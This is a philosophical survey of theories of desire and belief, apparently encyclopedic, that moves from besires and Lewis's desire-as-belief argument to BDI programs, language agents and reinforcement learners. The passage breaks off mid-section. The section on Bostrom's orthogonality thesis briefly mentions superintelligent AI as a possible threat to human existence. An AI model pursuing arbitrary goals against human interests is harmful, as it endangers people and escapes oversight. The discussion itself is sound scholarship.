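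Another reply accepts Smith's example but questions the inference. Some pocket knives have a blade and no corkscrew, but this does not mean that the corkscrew on another knife comes off. Similarly, the depressed man may now have a plain belief where he used to have a besire with the same moral content. The example would then show that moral beliefs do not always motivate, but not that the man's earlier state had two parts.

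### Pushmi-pullyu representations

Ruth Millikan thinks that states with both directions of fit are common in animals. In "Pushmi-Pullyu Representations" (1995), she describes signals that report a fact and direct behaviour at once. For example, a hen's food call brings her chicks to the place where she has found food. On Millikan's account, the call's function is whatever earlier calls did that explains why hens still make them. Those calls brought chicks to food, which required both that there was food there and that the chicks came. The call therefore means something like "here is food" and also "come here and eat".

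Each half of the hen's call can fail separately. The call is false if there is no food where she calls, and it goes unfulfilled if the chicks stay away. Millikan treats the honeybee's dance the same way, since it indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. A rabbit's thump also warns of danger and sends other rabbits to cover.

Millikan thinks that such a signal describes and directs at once, rather than joining a description to a separate command. The call leads a chick straight to the right movement, so the chick does not have to combine information about food with a desire to eat and work out what to do. She regards purely descriptive representations as more sophisticated, since an animal can use them only if it can also represent its goals and combine the two by inference. She finds representations that both describe and direct in human life too. A parent who says "We don't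 eat peas with our fingers" describes a custom and tells a child to follow it.

A Humean could ask whether a well-fed chick still comes to the food call. If it doesn't, hunger seems to supply the motivation, and the chick may only learn from the call where the food is. If it does, a single state does seem to both represent where the food is and motivate the chick to go there. Millikan's examples therefore suggest an experiment that varies the animal's needs while keeping the signal the same. They also make besires less mysterious than they seem in debates about virtue, because the chick need not have grasped a moral truth.

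### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Gregory, in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, defends desire-as-belief, the view that to desire to do something just is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it. A normative reason is anything that counts in favour of an action, whether moral or not. On this view, if a man has lost his scarf and believes that this gives him a reason to buy another, then he wants to buy one. "Desire" and "belief about a reason" are two names for the same state, each emphasising a different thing the state does. Someone who holds this view can therefore still accept that people have desires and that only desires motivate.

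This view explains why people revise their desires when they get new evidence. If someone offers you a spare plane ticket to China, you decide whether you want it by considering reasons such as the sights, the food and the weather. The view also reconciles three claims that otherwise seem inconsistent: that moral judgments are beliefs, that they can motivate, and that only desires can motivate.

Hunger seems to be a counterexample, because people get hungry whatever they think they have reason to do. Gregory replies that the word "hunger" covers both a feeling and a desire to eat. Someone on a religious fast can have the feeling without wanting food, and a polite guest can want to eat without feeling hungry. Normally people want to eat because they take the feeling to be a reason for eating.

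His reply to the argument from depression is to distinguish desire from motivation. A desire has the power to motivate but does not always do so, just as beer has the power to make people drunk even while the bottle is unopened. In one of his examples, Sally knows that she has very good reasons to give up smoking, but she goes on smoking. If asked, she would surely say that she would prefer to stop. Her problem is that she can't bring herself to do what she wants. The depressed man might likewise still want to help the charity. This reply works well for Sally, who is frustrated with herself and might try again tomorrow, but it is harder to accept for a man whose belief would never move him under any circumstances. We would have little reason to say that such a belief had the power to motivate him.

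Animals are a further difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rats seem to want to get away from cats, though they presumably have no concept of goodness. They presumably have no concept of a reason either. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid part of the problem by treating a desire as an appearance rather than a belief. On their view, to desire something is for it to appear good, somewhat as a face can look familiar. But according to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that rats have even a perceptual representation of goodness.

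### Lewis's argument against desire-as-belief

Lewis restated desire-as-belief as a claim about numbers, in "Desire as Belief" (1988) and "Desire as Belief II" (1996), so that he could test it against the standard theory of rational choice. In that theory, a rational person has a credence in each proposition, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and gives each proposition a value. C(A) is her credence that A is true, V(A) is how much she values A's being true, and A° (pronounced "A halo") is the proposition that A would be good. For simplicity, Lewis treats everything as either good or not good. The thesis is then:

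V(A) = C(A°)

On this view, someone who is 60 percent sure that A would be good desires A to degree 0.6. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that Lewis treats this as equivalent to saying that some states are both beliefs and desires. If Lewis's argument works, it also counts against besires of this kind.

The value of A is an average over the different ways in which A could come true, each weighted by how likely it is given A. Learning that A is true does not change how likely those ways are given A, so Lewis holds that it does not change V(A) either. Now suppose that the person learns A. Her credence in A° becomes C(A° | A), her earlier credence in A° given A, and the thesis requires V(A) to equal this new credence. But V(A) has not changed, and it used to equal C(A°). It follows that:

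C(A° | A) = C(A°)

A and A° must therefore be probabilistically independent. Lewis intends the thesis to hold for every rational person at every time, so A and A° must also stay independent whatever the person learns.

A made-up example shows why they do not. A resident wonders whether her city will build a tram, and whether building it would be good. A friend who knows both answers tells her only that at least one of them is yes. This rules out one of the four possibilities, that both answers are no. She divides her credences in the other three possibilities by their total, 0.8, so that they add up to 1 again.

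| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Built, and good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Built, not good | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Not built, but would be good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Not built, and would not be good | 0.20 | 0 |
| Credence that building it would be good | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| The same credence, given that the city builds it | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Before the conversation, the two credences in the bottom rows match. Afterwards, the thesis implies that she wants the tram to degree 0.75. If she then reads that the city will build it, her credence that it is good falls to 0.6, so the thesis implies that she wants it less. But learning that the tram will be built was not supposed to change how much she wants it.

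Lewis concludes that we should give up desire-as-belief and keep the usual rule for updating credences. Requiring only that desire be close or proportional to belief does not help because, as Hájek and Pettit observe, the two can move far apart. A 1995 paper by Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi adds a negative result, stated in its title, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*. These results concern a strict link between degrees of belief and degrees of desire in rational people, so they do not affect Nagel's claim that seeing a reason can produce a desire.

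### Replies to Lewis

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, uses the conditional credence instead, so that V(A) = C(A° | A). The resident's desire for the tram then stays at 0.6 after the conversation and after she reads the news. This is sensible in its own right, because her friend's remark gave her no evidence about how good the tram would be if the city built it. The remark made her more confident that a tram would be good, but only because it ruled out a case in which there was no tram.

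Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reports that Lewis answered that Price's formula amounts to V(A) = C(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Every rational person would then want the same ultimate thing, which is a much stronger claim than the one Lewis set out to refute. Campbell replies that G could differ between people. That avoids Lewis's complaint, but two people with the same beliefs could then want different things because they measured value by different standards. A Humean might reasonably call each person's standard a desire.

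In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes that a rational person desires things to the degree that she expects them to be good. He argues that this proposal is consistent with decision theory, and that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. If so, the proposal does not support one side over the other.

Campbell also raises his own objection to Lewis, arguing that if desire-as-belief is true, the credence in A° must already be a conditional credence, the credence that a good state of affairs obtains given A. Learning A would then not change it, and Lewis would be wrong to treat "A" and "A would be good", as the table does, as two propositions that can vary freely. But in earlier work on conditionals, Lewis argued that no proposition's credence can always equal a conditional credence. Campbell concedes that Lewis could use this result against him, but notes that it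 is controversial.

Byrne and Hájek's *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) instead proposes measuring desire with causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about, not by what it is evidence for. Suppose a woman finds a note in her diary that she will carry an umbrella today. This is evidence that she has heard a bad forecast, so she becomes more confident of rain and thinks the umbrella more useful. Learning that she will carry it has changed how much she values carrying it, so Lewis's argument fails on this measure of desire.

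Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, shows that the problem returns on several versions of causal decision theory. He has the person suppose that A were the case, rather than learn A, and derives a similar contradiction with some further assumptions about chance. One version avoids the contradiction, but he thinks it faces independent objections. Williams would rather question whether every proposition can be learned. It is not obvious that the resident could learn "built or good" and nothing else. She could hear it from her friend, but she would also learn that her friend had said it, and that might affect her credences in other ways.

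Hájek and Pettit object that Lewis keeps A° fixed while the person's credences change. If "good" means something like "I approve of it", then the proposition she expresses by "the tram would be good" can change when her state of mind changes. The 0.75 in the table is then her credence in the old proposition, and there may be a new proposition in which her credence matches her desire. Lewis thought this reply too easy, since one can nearly always find some proposition with the right credence. Hájek and Pettit answer that established ethical theories give the shift a principled basis. For example, on some theories the right act is the one that maximises expected goodness by the agent's own credences, so what counts as right for her depends on what she believes.

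Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, separate facts about what happens from facts about what is good. If a person's credences about the two are independent, learning more about what happens never disturbs the match between desire and belief. The resident's original credences are independent, since her 0.3 credence that the city will build the tram and that it would be good is the product of her 0.5 credence in the first and her 0.6 credence in the second. Her friend's remark caused trouble because it made these credences correlated. But Bradley and List see no reason to insist that, given such a correlation, learning that something will happen must leave the desire for it unchanged. If news that the tram is coming makes her less confident that it is good, we should expect her to want it less.

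Bradley and Stefánsson later gave that reply some support. In *Desire, expectation, and invariance* (2016), they argue that Lewis's assumption about learning A is inconsistent with the standard version of the decision theory he was using. However, they also refute, without that assumption, every version of desire-as-belief that allows only two levels of goodness. The simple equation V(A) = C(A°) therefore still faces an objection even if Lewis's own argument fails. Gregory sets Lewis's objection aside. On his account, reasons vary in strength, so a defender could try to match the strength of a desire to the believed strength of a reason instead of to a credence.

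### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) brought this dispute into the debate about AI with his orthogonality thesis, which says that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. On this view, a very intelligent system could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal. John Danaher's review, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), describes the thesis as central to Bostrom's case that superintelligent AI could threaten human existence.

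The Humean theory would block the objection that an intelligent enough system would discover what is good and therefore pursue it. But Bostrom describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false.

One reply is that a system might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivating belief. This works against the view that moral beliefs have only some motivational force. It does not work against McDowell if the system sees things as a virtuous person does, because competing desires would be silenced instead of weighed. It also fails if all desires are beliefs about reasons. A system that wanted to count sand would then believe it had a reason to, and good evidence to the contrary ought to remove the desire. Some critics add that relying on stronger desires comes close to accepting the Humean theory, since it leaves beliefs with only a weak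 power to motivate.

Bostrom's second possibility is that even a very intelligent system might lack the motivating beliefs. He cites Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, a system might plan very well but lack the faculty needed to understand moral facts. A moral realist could object that no special faculty is needed, and that a system good at discovering truths in general would discover moral ones too. Bostrom can define intelligence to exclude this general ability, but then we learn less from his thesis about the systems people are likely to build, which may be good at both planning and discovering truths.

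Finally, a highly intelligent system might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires. Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis would still hold if engineers could make such a system pursue any given goal, but that condition is close to what he needs to prove. He is right that someone can reject the Humean theory and accept the orthogonality thesis, but some ways of rejecting the theory are incompatible with the thesis. If intelligence reliably led to true moral beliefs, and those beliefs always overrode other motives, many goals would be impossible for very intelligent systems.

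Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for a narrower thesis without entering the dispute about motivation. He grants that Bostrom's thesis is false taken literally, since a system that wanted to be much less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the system's own intelligence, and goals too complex to use. Anyone who denies the narrower thesis for some other goal has to say that no efficient program with that goal could exist, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to design one. Some authors expect intelligent systems to converge on moral behaviour. Armstrong cites András Kornai, who starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of others. A defender of that argument would have to explain what would stop engineers from designing an efficient program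 with an immoral goal.

Armstrong's case is easiest for a system whose goal is a separate component, such as a formula that scores outcomes. An engineer could replace the formula and leave the planning and prediction unchanged. But Armstrong notes that neural networks and humans have no clear, separate part of this kind, so he has to argue differently for them. One of his arguments is that humans have had an enormous range of goals, and that engineers who could build a human-level AI could probably give it any goal that some human has had.

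## Programs that store beliefs and goals separately

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that philosophers made too much of the difference between beliefs and desires. In May 1989 he heard Jonathan Dancy, who explains actions by pairs of beliefs, lecture at Stanford on cognitive theories of motivation. In *Notes on Cognitive Theories of Motivation* (1989), McCarthy responded by asking how one would design a program that does what it thinks will satisfy its desires. He saw several ways to get such a program to act, corresponding roughly to different philosophical views of motivation. They seemed to him so nearly equivalent that much of the argument about which was right was pointless.

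### McCarthy's eating program

McCarthy's program has a database of sentences in a logical language. Its sensors add sentences that describe what they detect, and logical inference adds more. He calls the sentences in one data structure the program's beliefs, and he thinks the way they function justifies the name.

A program that only drew inferences would never do anything. McCarthy therefore allows sentences of the form *decide_to_do(x)*, which mean that the program has decided to do x right away. A subroutine, which is a separate piece of code, searches the beliefs for sentences of this form. When it finds one that names an action the program can perform immediately, the program performs it. In the simplest version, only one rule can produce such a sentence:

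empty_stomach → decide_to_do(eat)

McCarthy says that one could regard this system as having no desires, because it goes from an empty stomach to eating almost by reflex. If someone asked the program whether it was hungry, it would not say yes, since its database contains no such sentence. He then breaks the rule in two:

- empty_stomach, and other conditions → want(eat)
- want(eat), and other conditions → decide_to_do(eat)

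Because of the other conditions, the program can have an empty stomach without wanting to eat, for example when it is ill. It can also want to eat but wait, for example until a meeting ends. McCarthy says the extra step is "not logically fundamental", since one could put all the conditions into a single long rule. But he thinks the step may be essential in practice, and that human desires probably work as intermediate steps too.

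An intermediate step can reduce the number of rules the program needs. Suppose that four things can make it hungry, and that hunger can affect its behaviour in five ways, such as making it look for a shop or answer "yes" when asked if it is hungry. Linking each cause directly to each effect takes twenty rules, but linking each cause to *want(eat)*, and *want(eat)* to each effect, takes only nine.

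McCarthy concludes that we can decide whether to classify some things as beliefs "according to convenience". The sentence *want(eat)* is stored in the same data structure as *empty_stomach*, so it is a belief if we classify it by where it is stored. Some philosophers defend a similar view of people. *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, for instance, reduces desires and intentions to beliefs, and practical reasoning to a kind of theoretical reasoning.

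However, if *want(eat)* is a belief, it is hard to say what it is about. It might describe the program as wanting to eat, but then the want itself would have to be somewhere else in the program, and it isn't. It might mean that eating would be good, or it might be an instruction to eat. In "Directive Content" (2020), the philosopher Patrick Butlin raises this problem for representations in general. According to his abstract on PhilArchive, we do not know what makes a representation an instruction to perform an action rather than a description of the action as having a certain value.

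McCarthy's own standard suggests that where a sentence is stored should not determine whether it is a belief or a desire. If sentences count as beliefs because of how they function, *want(eat)* should count as a desire if it functions as one, and it partly does. If an engineer deleted it and blocked the rule that produces it, the program would still record that its stomach was empty but would no longer eat. However, a desire in Stalnaker's sense would lead the program to use whatever means it believed would work, and *want(eat)* can lead only to eating. If the food were behind a closed door, the program would not open the door. It would need a more general rule that makes it decide to perform an action when it wants a result and believes the action would bring it about. With that rule, the program would use one sentence as a desire and another as a belief about means, even though both were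 in the same database.

The subroutine carries out every decision in the same way, so it cannot explain why the program eats instead of doing something else. This is a problem for a Humean, who might look for the desire in the subroutine because no sentence produces any action without it.

### Belief-desire-intention programs

Other researchers built the distinction into the structure of their programs. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs take their name from a theory of human planning that the philosopher Michael Bratman set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). In the 1990s, the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff formalized Bratman's theory and turned it into a software design.

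*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes three kinds of state. Beliefs are the program's information, which may be incomplete or wrong, about itself, other agents and its surroundings. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Programs in languages such as AgentSpeak and Jason commonly hold a set of beliefs, a set of goals and a set of plans, where a plan specifies what to do given certain beliefs and goals.

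A control loop connects these stores. Suppose a hospital robot has the goal of delivering medicine to a ward on the third floor. The program first updates its beliefs from the robot's sensors. It then looks for plans that suit its goals and beliefs, and finds one that uses the lift and one that uses the ramp. It chooses the lift, records this as an intention, and carries out the first step. Before the next step, it checks its beliefs again. If the lift has broken down, it drops that intention and looks for another plan, but keeps the goal of delivering the medicine. Once it believes the medicine has arrived, it drops the goal.

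One reason the program needs intentions as well as desires is that deliberation takes time. If the lift and the ramp are equally good, the robot's beliefs and desires favour neither, and a robot that reconsidered at every step might turn back and forth in the corridor. An intention commits the robot to one route until something important changes. *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (2019) finds two roles for intention in the work of the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. An intention limits which other actions and desires the agent will consider, and it is a product of practical reasoning.

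Another reason is that intentions have to satisfy stricter conditions than desires. Someone can want to spend Saturday at the beach and also want to spend it at home, but she can't sensibly intend both. *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (2021) gives a logic in which an agent may desire a statement and also desire its negation. *Tractable reasoning about Agent Programming in Dynamic Preference Logic* (2019) uses a simpler notion of desire, which has to be consistent, and adds Bratman's conditions on intention. It ranks the possible worlds, meaning all the ways things might be for all the agent knows, once by how plausible they are and once by how desirable they are. The agent believes φ if φ is true in all the most plausible worlds, and desires φ if φ is true in all the most desirable ones. It may intend φ only if:

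G(φ) ∧ E(φ) ∧ ¬B(φ)

Here G(φ) means that the agent desires φ, E(φ) means that φ is true in at least one possible world, and ¬B(φ) means that the agent does not already believe φ. So an agent cannot intend something it thinks is impossible or already true.

These definitions have the odd consequence that an agent desires whatever it is certain will happen. Suppose a woman's most desirable worlds are ones in which she has a sunny picnic, and she then learns that it will certainly rain. Every world still possible for her has rain in it, including the most desirable ones, so by definition she desires rain, although the last condition stops her from intending it. Her ranking of the worlds doesn't change, and she still ranks sunny picnics above wet ones. An engineer looking for something in this agent that persists like a desire should therefore look at the ranking, not at the list of statements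 the agent desires at a given moment.

The robot's intention also changes with its beliefs, but it is not a belief. The robot should drop the belief that the medicine is on the ward when it finds that the medicine isn't there, whereas it drops the intention to deliver the medicine when it finds that the medicine is there. It also drops the intention if delivery becomes impossible, much as people with adaptive preferences stop wanting what they cannot get. These intentions are consistent with the Humean theory of motivation, since the robot forms them from its beliefs and goals.

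BDI programs are no longer central to work on AI agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for a graduate course, covers them in one subsection, and most of the book is about agents that run on language models. But having beliefs and goals written out separately is still useful for checking why a machine made a decision, because an engineer can see what it believed and what it was trying to do.

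### Language agents

A language agent also keeps written records of facts and goals, but it uses a language model to decide what to do with them. A model such as GPT-4 retains nothing from one call to the next, so any earlier information it needs must be in the prompt. The rest of the agent is ordinary software that stores memories, adds them to the prompt along with the agent's goals, and turns the model's answer into an action.

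The standard example in this debate is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues described in 2023. Sorbonne Université's lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describe how its 25 characters work. At each step, the program puts a character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories in a prompt and asks a language model what the character should do next. The program then carries out that action in the town and records what the character observes, such as Isabella seeing Maria at the café.

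Each character's memory soon becomes too long to include in full, so the program also uses the model to score memories for importance and pick out the relevant ones. From time to time it prompts the model to draw general conclusions about the character's values and relationships, and stores these as well. Every day the model writes a plan for the character and can revise it if something unexpected happens. One character began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She invited every resident of the town, asked them what activities they would like, and used their suggestions.

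Many later agents have the same two parts. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds prompts, processes the model's answers, calls external tools and tracks the state of the task. The harness repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done, without a person guiding each step. For example, a coding assistant's goal might be to make a failing test pass. The harness gives the model the request and the relevant files, runs the code the model writes, and adds the new test result to the next prompt. Unlike a character in Smallville, this agent gets its goal from a user and may keep it for only an hour.

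Some researchers think the added software makes an important difference to agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argue that language models are not yet agents, but that one might build an agent by combining the Smallville design with modules like those of Coscientist, another system built on a language model.

### Do language agents have desires?

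In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue from the stored sentences that language agents have desires. They identify the Smallville character's desire for a party with a sentence saying that she desires it, and her beliefs with other sentences in her memory. On theories that focus on dispositions, the evidence is her long series of invitations and conversations, which would be hard to explain if a party were not her goal. The program also uses a character's goals to determine whether she should attend to something new, which fits part of Sinhababu's richer notion of desire.

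Other theories require something inside the agent to represent what it believes or wants. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required states that can be true or false or otherwise match the world, that have causal powers, and that mostly obey the generalisations of common-sense psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that the stored sentences clearly meet these requirements. Fodor thought that people think in an inner language, and they write that the inner language of these agents is English. They accept that a language agent may not have desires if desire requires conscious pleasure or has to work the way it does in the human brain.

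But software does not have to use an English sentence in a file the way its words suggest. A programmer could make the software insert "not" into every goal before passing it to the model. The file would still list a party as something the character desires, but she would try to prevent one. As with McCarthy's *want(eat)*, the sentence is a desire only if the rest of the system uses it as one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can accept this, because they appeal to the sentence's effects on behaviour as well as to its words.

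Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument also needs to avoid attributing desires to puppets. According to the Sorbonne slides, they propose that something lacks mental states if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. A puppeteer's beliefs and desires explain a marionette's movements, but no designer decided what each Smallville character would do. However, if the language model itself had beliefs and desires about what a character should do next, those might explain everything she does, and her desires would then be no more real than a marionette's. A commenter in the discussion of *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* suggests instead that a system might achieve long-term goals even though none of its core components wants to, and thinks this is common in corporations.

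Butlin is more sceptical about desire, though he thinks that many language agents are agents. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, "The agency in language agents" is about whether they act at all, given that they choose what to do by querying a language model. As the Sorbonne slides present it, Butlin's test is whether a system's sensitivity to instrumental value may explain its outputs. A system has this sensitivity if information about its goals changes it in ways that make it more likely to achieve them through several steps of interaction. The test excludes systems whose useful behaviour comes entirely from their designers' knowledge. It would exclude McCarthy's program, because McCarthy wrote the rule that makes it eat. The characters in Smallville pass because they can use their memories and reflections to choose better actions. Reflexion, a language agent built to evaluate its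 own attempts, passes even more clearly.

However, Butlin denies that having a goal is enough for having a desire. He uses an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that one is off. He sees nothing good about doing this, and it is unconnected to anything else he cares about. The state combines with his beliefs to produce action, but it seems to give him no reason to turn on radios. Butlin concludes that typical human desires do more than combine with beliefs to produce action, and that the goals of language agents may lack this additional role.

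Butlin adds two conditions. The first is that the agent must use its goals in practical reasoning, which means that its way of selecting actions must count as succeeding or failing according to whether the actions serve the goals. Training gives a language model the function of predicting text. The model may also have learned to respond to a stated goal with actions that would achieve it, which Butlin treats as an open empirical question. A model could plausibly learn this, since the people who wrote its training text had goals, and *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that an idealised model of text could also model the beliefs, desires and intentions of agents.

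Butlin's second condition is that an agent must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent. People do this when frustration leads them to give up one of two conflicting aims, or when they reflect on a desire and decide to resist it. The characters in Smallville do not meet this condition, because their designers fixed their goals, and the characters' reflections draw on memories without revising those goals. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* raises a different doubt by arguing that next-word predictors are bound to have intransitive preferences. An agent that preferred tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink it started with and less money. But people sometimes have intransitive preferences too, and Butlin requires only processes that tend toward coherence.

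The second condition may put too much weight on where a desire came from. If a hypnotist gave a man a wish to learn the cello, and he practised every day and was miserable when he missed a lesson, we would probably say that he wanted to learn. The condition is more plausible as a claim about how desires can change afterwards. The man could give up the cello if it ruined his marriage, whereas the radio habit in Quinn's example would persist whatever else the person cared about. Nobody acquires innate hunger by reflection, but Butlin does not count it as a desire. His "Why Hunger is not a Desire" (2017) distinguishes desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food.

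The disagreement partly depends on what we use the concept of desire for. *AI Wellbeing* is about whether an agent's life goes better when it gets what it wants, and it seems doubtful that turning on another radio would make Quinn's life go better. In the Humean theory, desires only have to explain action, and Quinn's state might be enough for that. He has a desire in the thin sense if he would plug a radio in or replace its batteries to get it working. If his hand just goes to the switch whenever he sees a silent radio, he has something closer to McCarthy's reflex. A language agent could likewise fail both of Butlin's conditions and still have a belief and a desire that together explain what it does.

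### The four questions

Suppose the party planner's memory contains the sentence "The café is free on 14 February", and her list of goals contains "Hold a Valentine's Day party". If she learns that someone else has booked the café, the program adds a new sentence to her memory and leaves the old one unchanged. She should then stop relying on the old sentence, provided the program retrieves the new one and the model gives it more weight. So the state that changes like a belief is the information the whole system acts on, rather than a single line of text. The goal stays on the list while there is no party, but this alone is little evidence that it works like a desire, because the old sentence about the café also stays in memory.

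The two sentences differ more clearly in what they lead her to do. She invites people because there is not yet a party, but she does not try to get the other booking cancelled to make her memory true. The invitations are better evidence of a desire than anything she might say she wants. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports an experiment in which language models could vary the quality of their work. They responded to urging, role-play instructions and signs of harm, but did not work better when this would bring about outcomes they had said they preferred. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a way to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. It defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. By this definition, a character who could invite the whole town but stopped after two people would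 be less goal-directed, even with the same goal sentence.

The designers of Smallville intended the memory to record events and the goal to guide plans. The language model was not trained for these two jobs as such, though it was trained on a great deal of text in which people try to get what they want. The jobs can overlap in the characters' biographies. If a biography says that a character is a generous host, the sentence describes her and also makes the model more likely to have her offer people food. It may then work like Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once, even if the program stores it as a fact.

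Anyone with access to the files can edit the memory and the goal separately. To test whether they also have separate effects, one could change each in turn and rerun the simulation. If a new memory says that the café is closed, the planner should look for another place to hold the party. If her goal changes to finishing a painting, she should stop inviting people but give the same answers about when the café is free. These results would be good evidence that the agent as a whole has something like a belief and a desire, whatever the language model contains.

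Training can make the separation less complete. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a harness may use reinforcement learning, which changes an agent's behaviour through reward. If rewarding the party planner for throwing parties over thousands of runs had changed the model's weights, she might keep sending invitations after someone deleted the goal from her file.

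## Reinforcement learners that predict, value or do both at once

Reinforcement learning can produce an agent that has learned numbers instead of a written goal that someone could delete. What these numbers measure depends on the agent's design. Some agents estimate separately what will happen and how good it would be, while others store a single number for each action.

A box with two levers is enough to compare these learners. The left lever gives food with probability 0.9, the right lever gives water with probability 0.5, and food and water are each worth 1.

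### Three ways to choose a lever

A planner has a world model and a separate estimate of reward. The world model gives P(o | a), the probability of outcome o after action a, and the reward estimate gives R(o), which is how much that outcome is worth. To find the value of an action, the planner multiplies the two for every possible outcome and adds up the results:

value(a) = Σ P(o | a) × R(o)

This comes to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the left lever and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the right, so the planner presses left. If a reward is several steps away, the planner searches forward through the situations each action could lead to.

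A value learner stores only the value of each action. In a common method called Q-learning, Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in situation s. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives the rule for updating it after each action:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the new situation, s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far the old value moves toward the new evidence. In the lever box, each trial ends with the press, so there is no later reward to add and the rule moves Q toward r. After many presses, the learner has stored about 0.9 for left and 0.5 for right, but nothing about food or water.

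The successor representation, which *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits to the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, lies between these two designs. It stores how much time the agent can expect to spend in each future situation, and multiplies these expectations by reward weights. *Reward Bases* derives it from the usual definition of value. Let r be a list of the rewards in each situation, and let T be a table of the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the agent's current policy. The values of all the situations are then the rewards there, plus the discounted rewards expected one step later, two steps later and so on:

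V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + …

Since every term contains r, we can take it outside a bracket:

V = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = Mr

The I counts the situation the agent is already in, and M is a table of expected future visits. If we ignore discounting, the entry for food after a left press is 0.9, and multiplying it by food's weight of 1 gives 0.9 again.

### The outcome-devaluation test

All three agents prefer the left lever, so we can't tell them apart until something changes. Psychologists have the same problem with animals, and one solution is to make the outcome of an action less attractive. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers trained mice to press a lever for one flavour of a drink. Before one test the mice could drink that flavour for 45 minutes, and before another they had a different flavour. The lever gave nothing during either test, so the mice could not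 learn from new deliveries. Mice with limited training pressed significantly less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, which suggests that they knew what the lever produced.

Suppose food becomes worthless to our three agents, perhaps because they have eaten their fill. The planner changes R(food) from 1 to 0. Left is now worth 0.9 × 0 = 0 and right is still worth 0.5, so the planner switches to right at once. The successor representation agent also switches at once, because its expectation of food stays at 0.9 but the weight on food is now 0. Both agents have to find out that food is worthless, but they can do this by tasting it anywhere, without touching a lever.

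The value learner has no number for food that it could change, so it has to press the left lever and get no reward before it lowers that lever's value. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded press takes a tenth off the stored value, which falls from 0.9 to 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53 and then 0.48. It takes six unrewarded presses for the left lever's value to drop below the right lever's. A learner whose food was still good would slow down in the same way during a test with no deliveries, so experimenters compare animals with and without the devaluation.

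Rats can behave like either kind of agent. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had two levers that produced different foods. After eating their fill of one food, they pressed its lever less than the other during a five-minute test without food deliveries, whether or not they had received cocaine. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, researchers made rats averse to a food by pairing it with nausea, but the rats still pressed its lever as much as the controls did while the lever delivered nothing. When the lever delivered the food again, saline-treated rats pressed less. We would expect this of a value learner, which has to experience the bad result of the press itself.

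However, while the rats kept pressing, they went less often to the food tray. They had learned that the food was bad, but this changed only one of their actions. The test therefore shows what controls a particular action, and a single animal may have both kinds of control. Persistent pressing also does not prove that an animal lacks a world model. Garrett, Allan and Daw warn in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* that control by a model can produce it too. For example, a planner that thought the lever gave a different food from the one that made it sick would have no reason to stop pressing.

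### Changing the world instead

The successor representation passes the devaluation test, but it does worse when the facts change. Suppose the left lever now opens a blue room with food, and the right lever opens a red room with water, with the same probabilities as before. After the agents have learned this, an experimenter swaps what the rooms contain and puts each agent directly into the rooms, so that it discovers the swap without pressing a lever.

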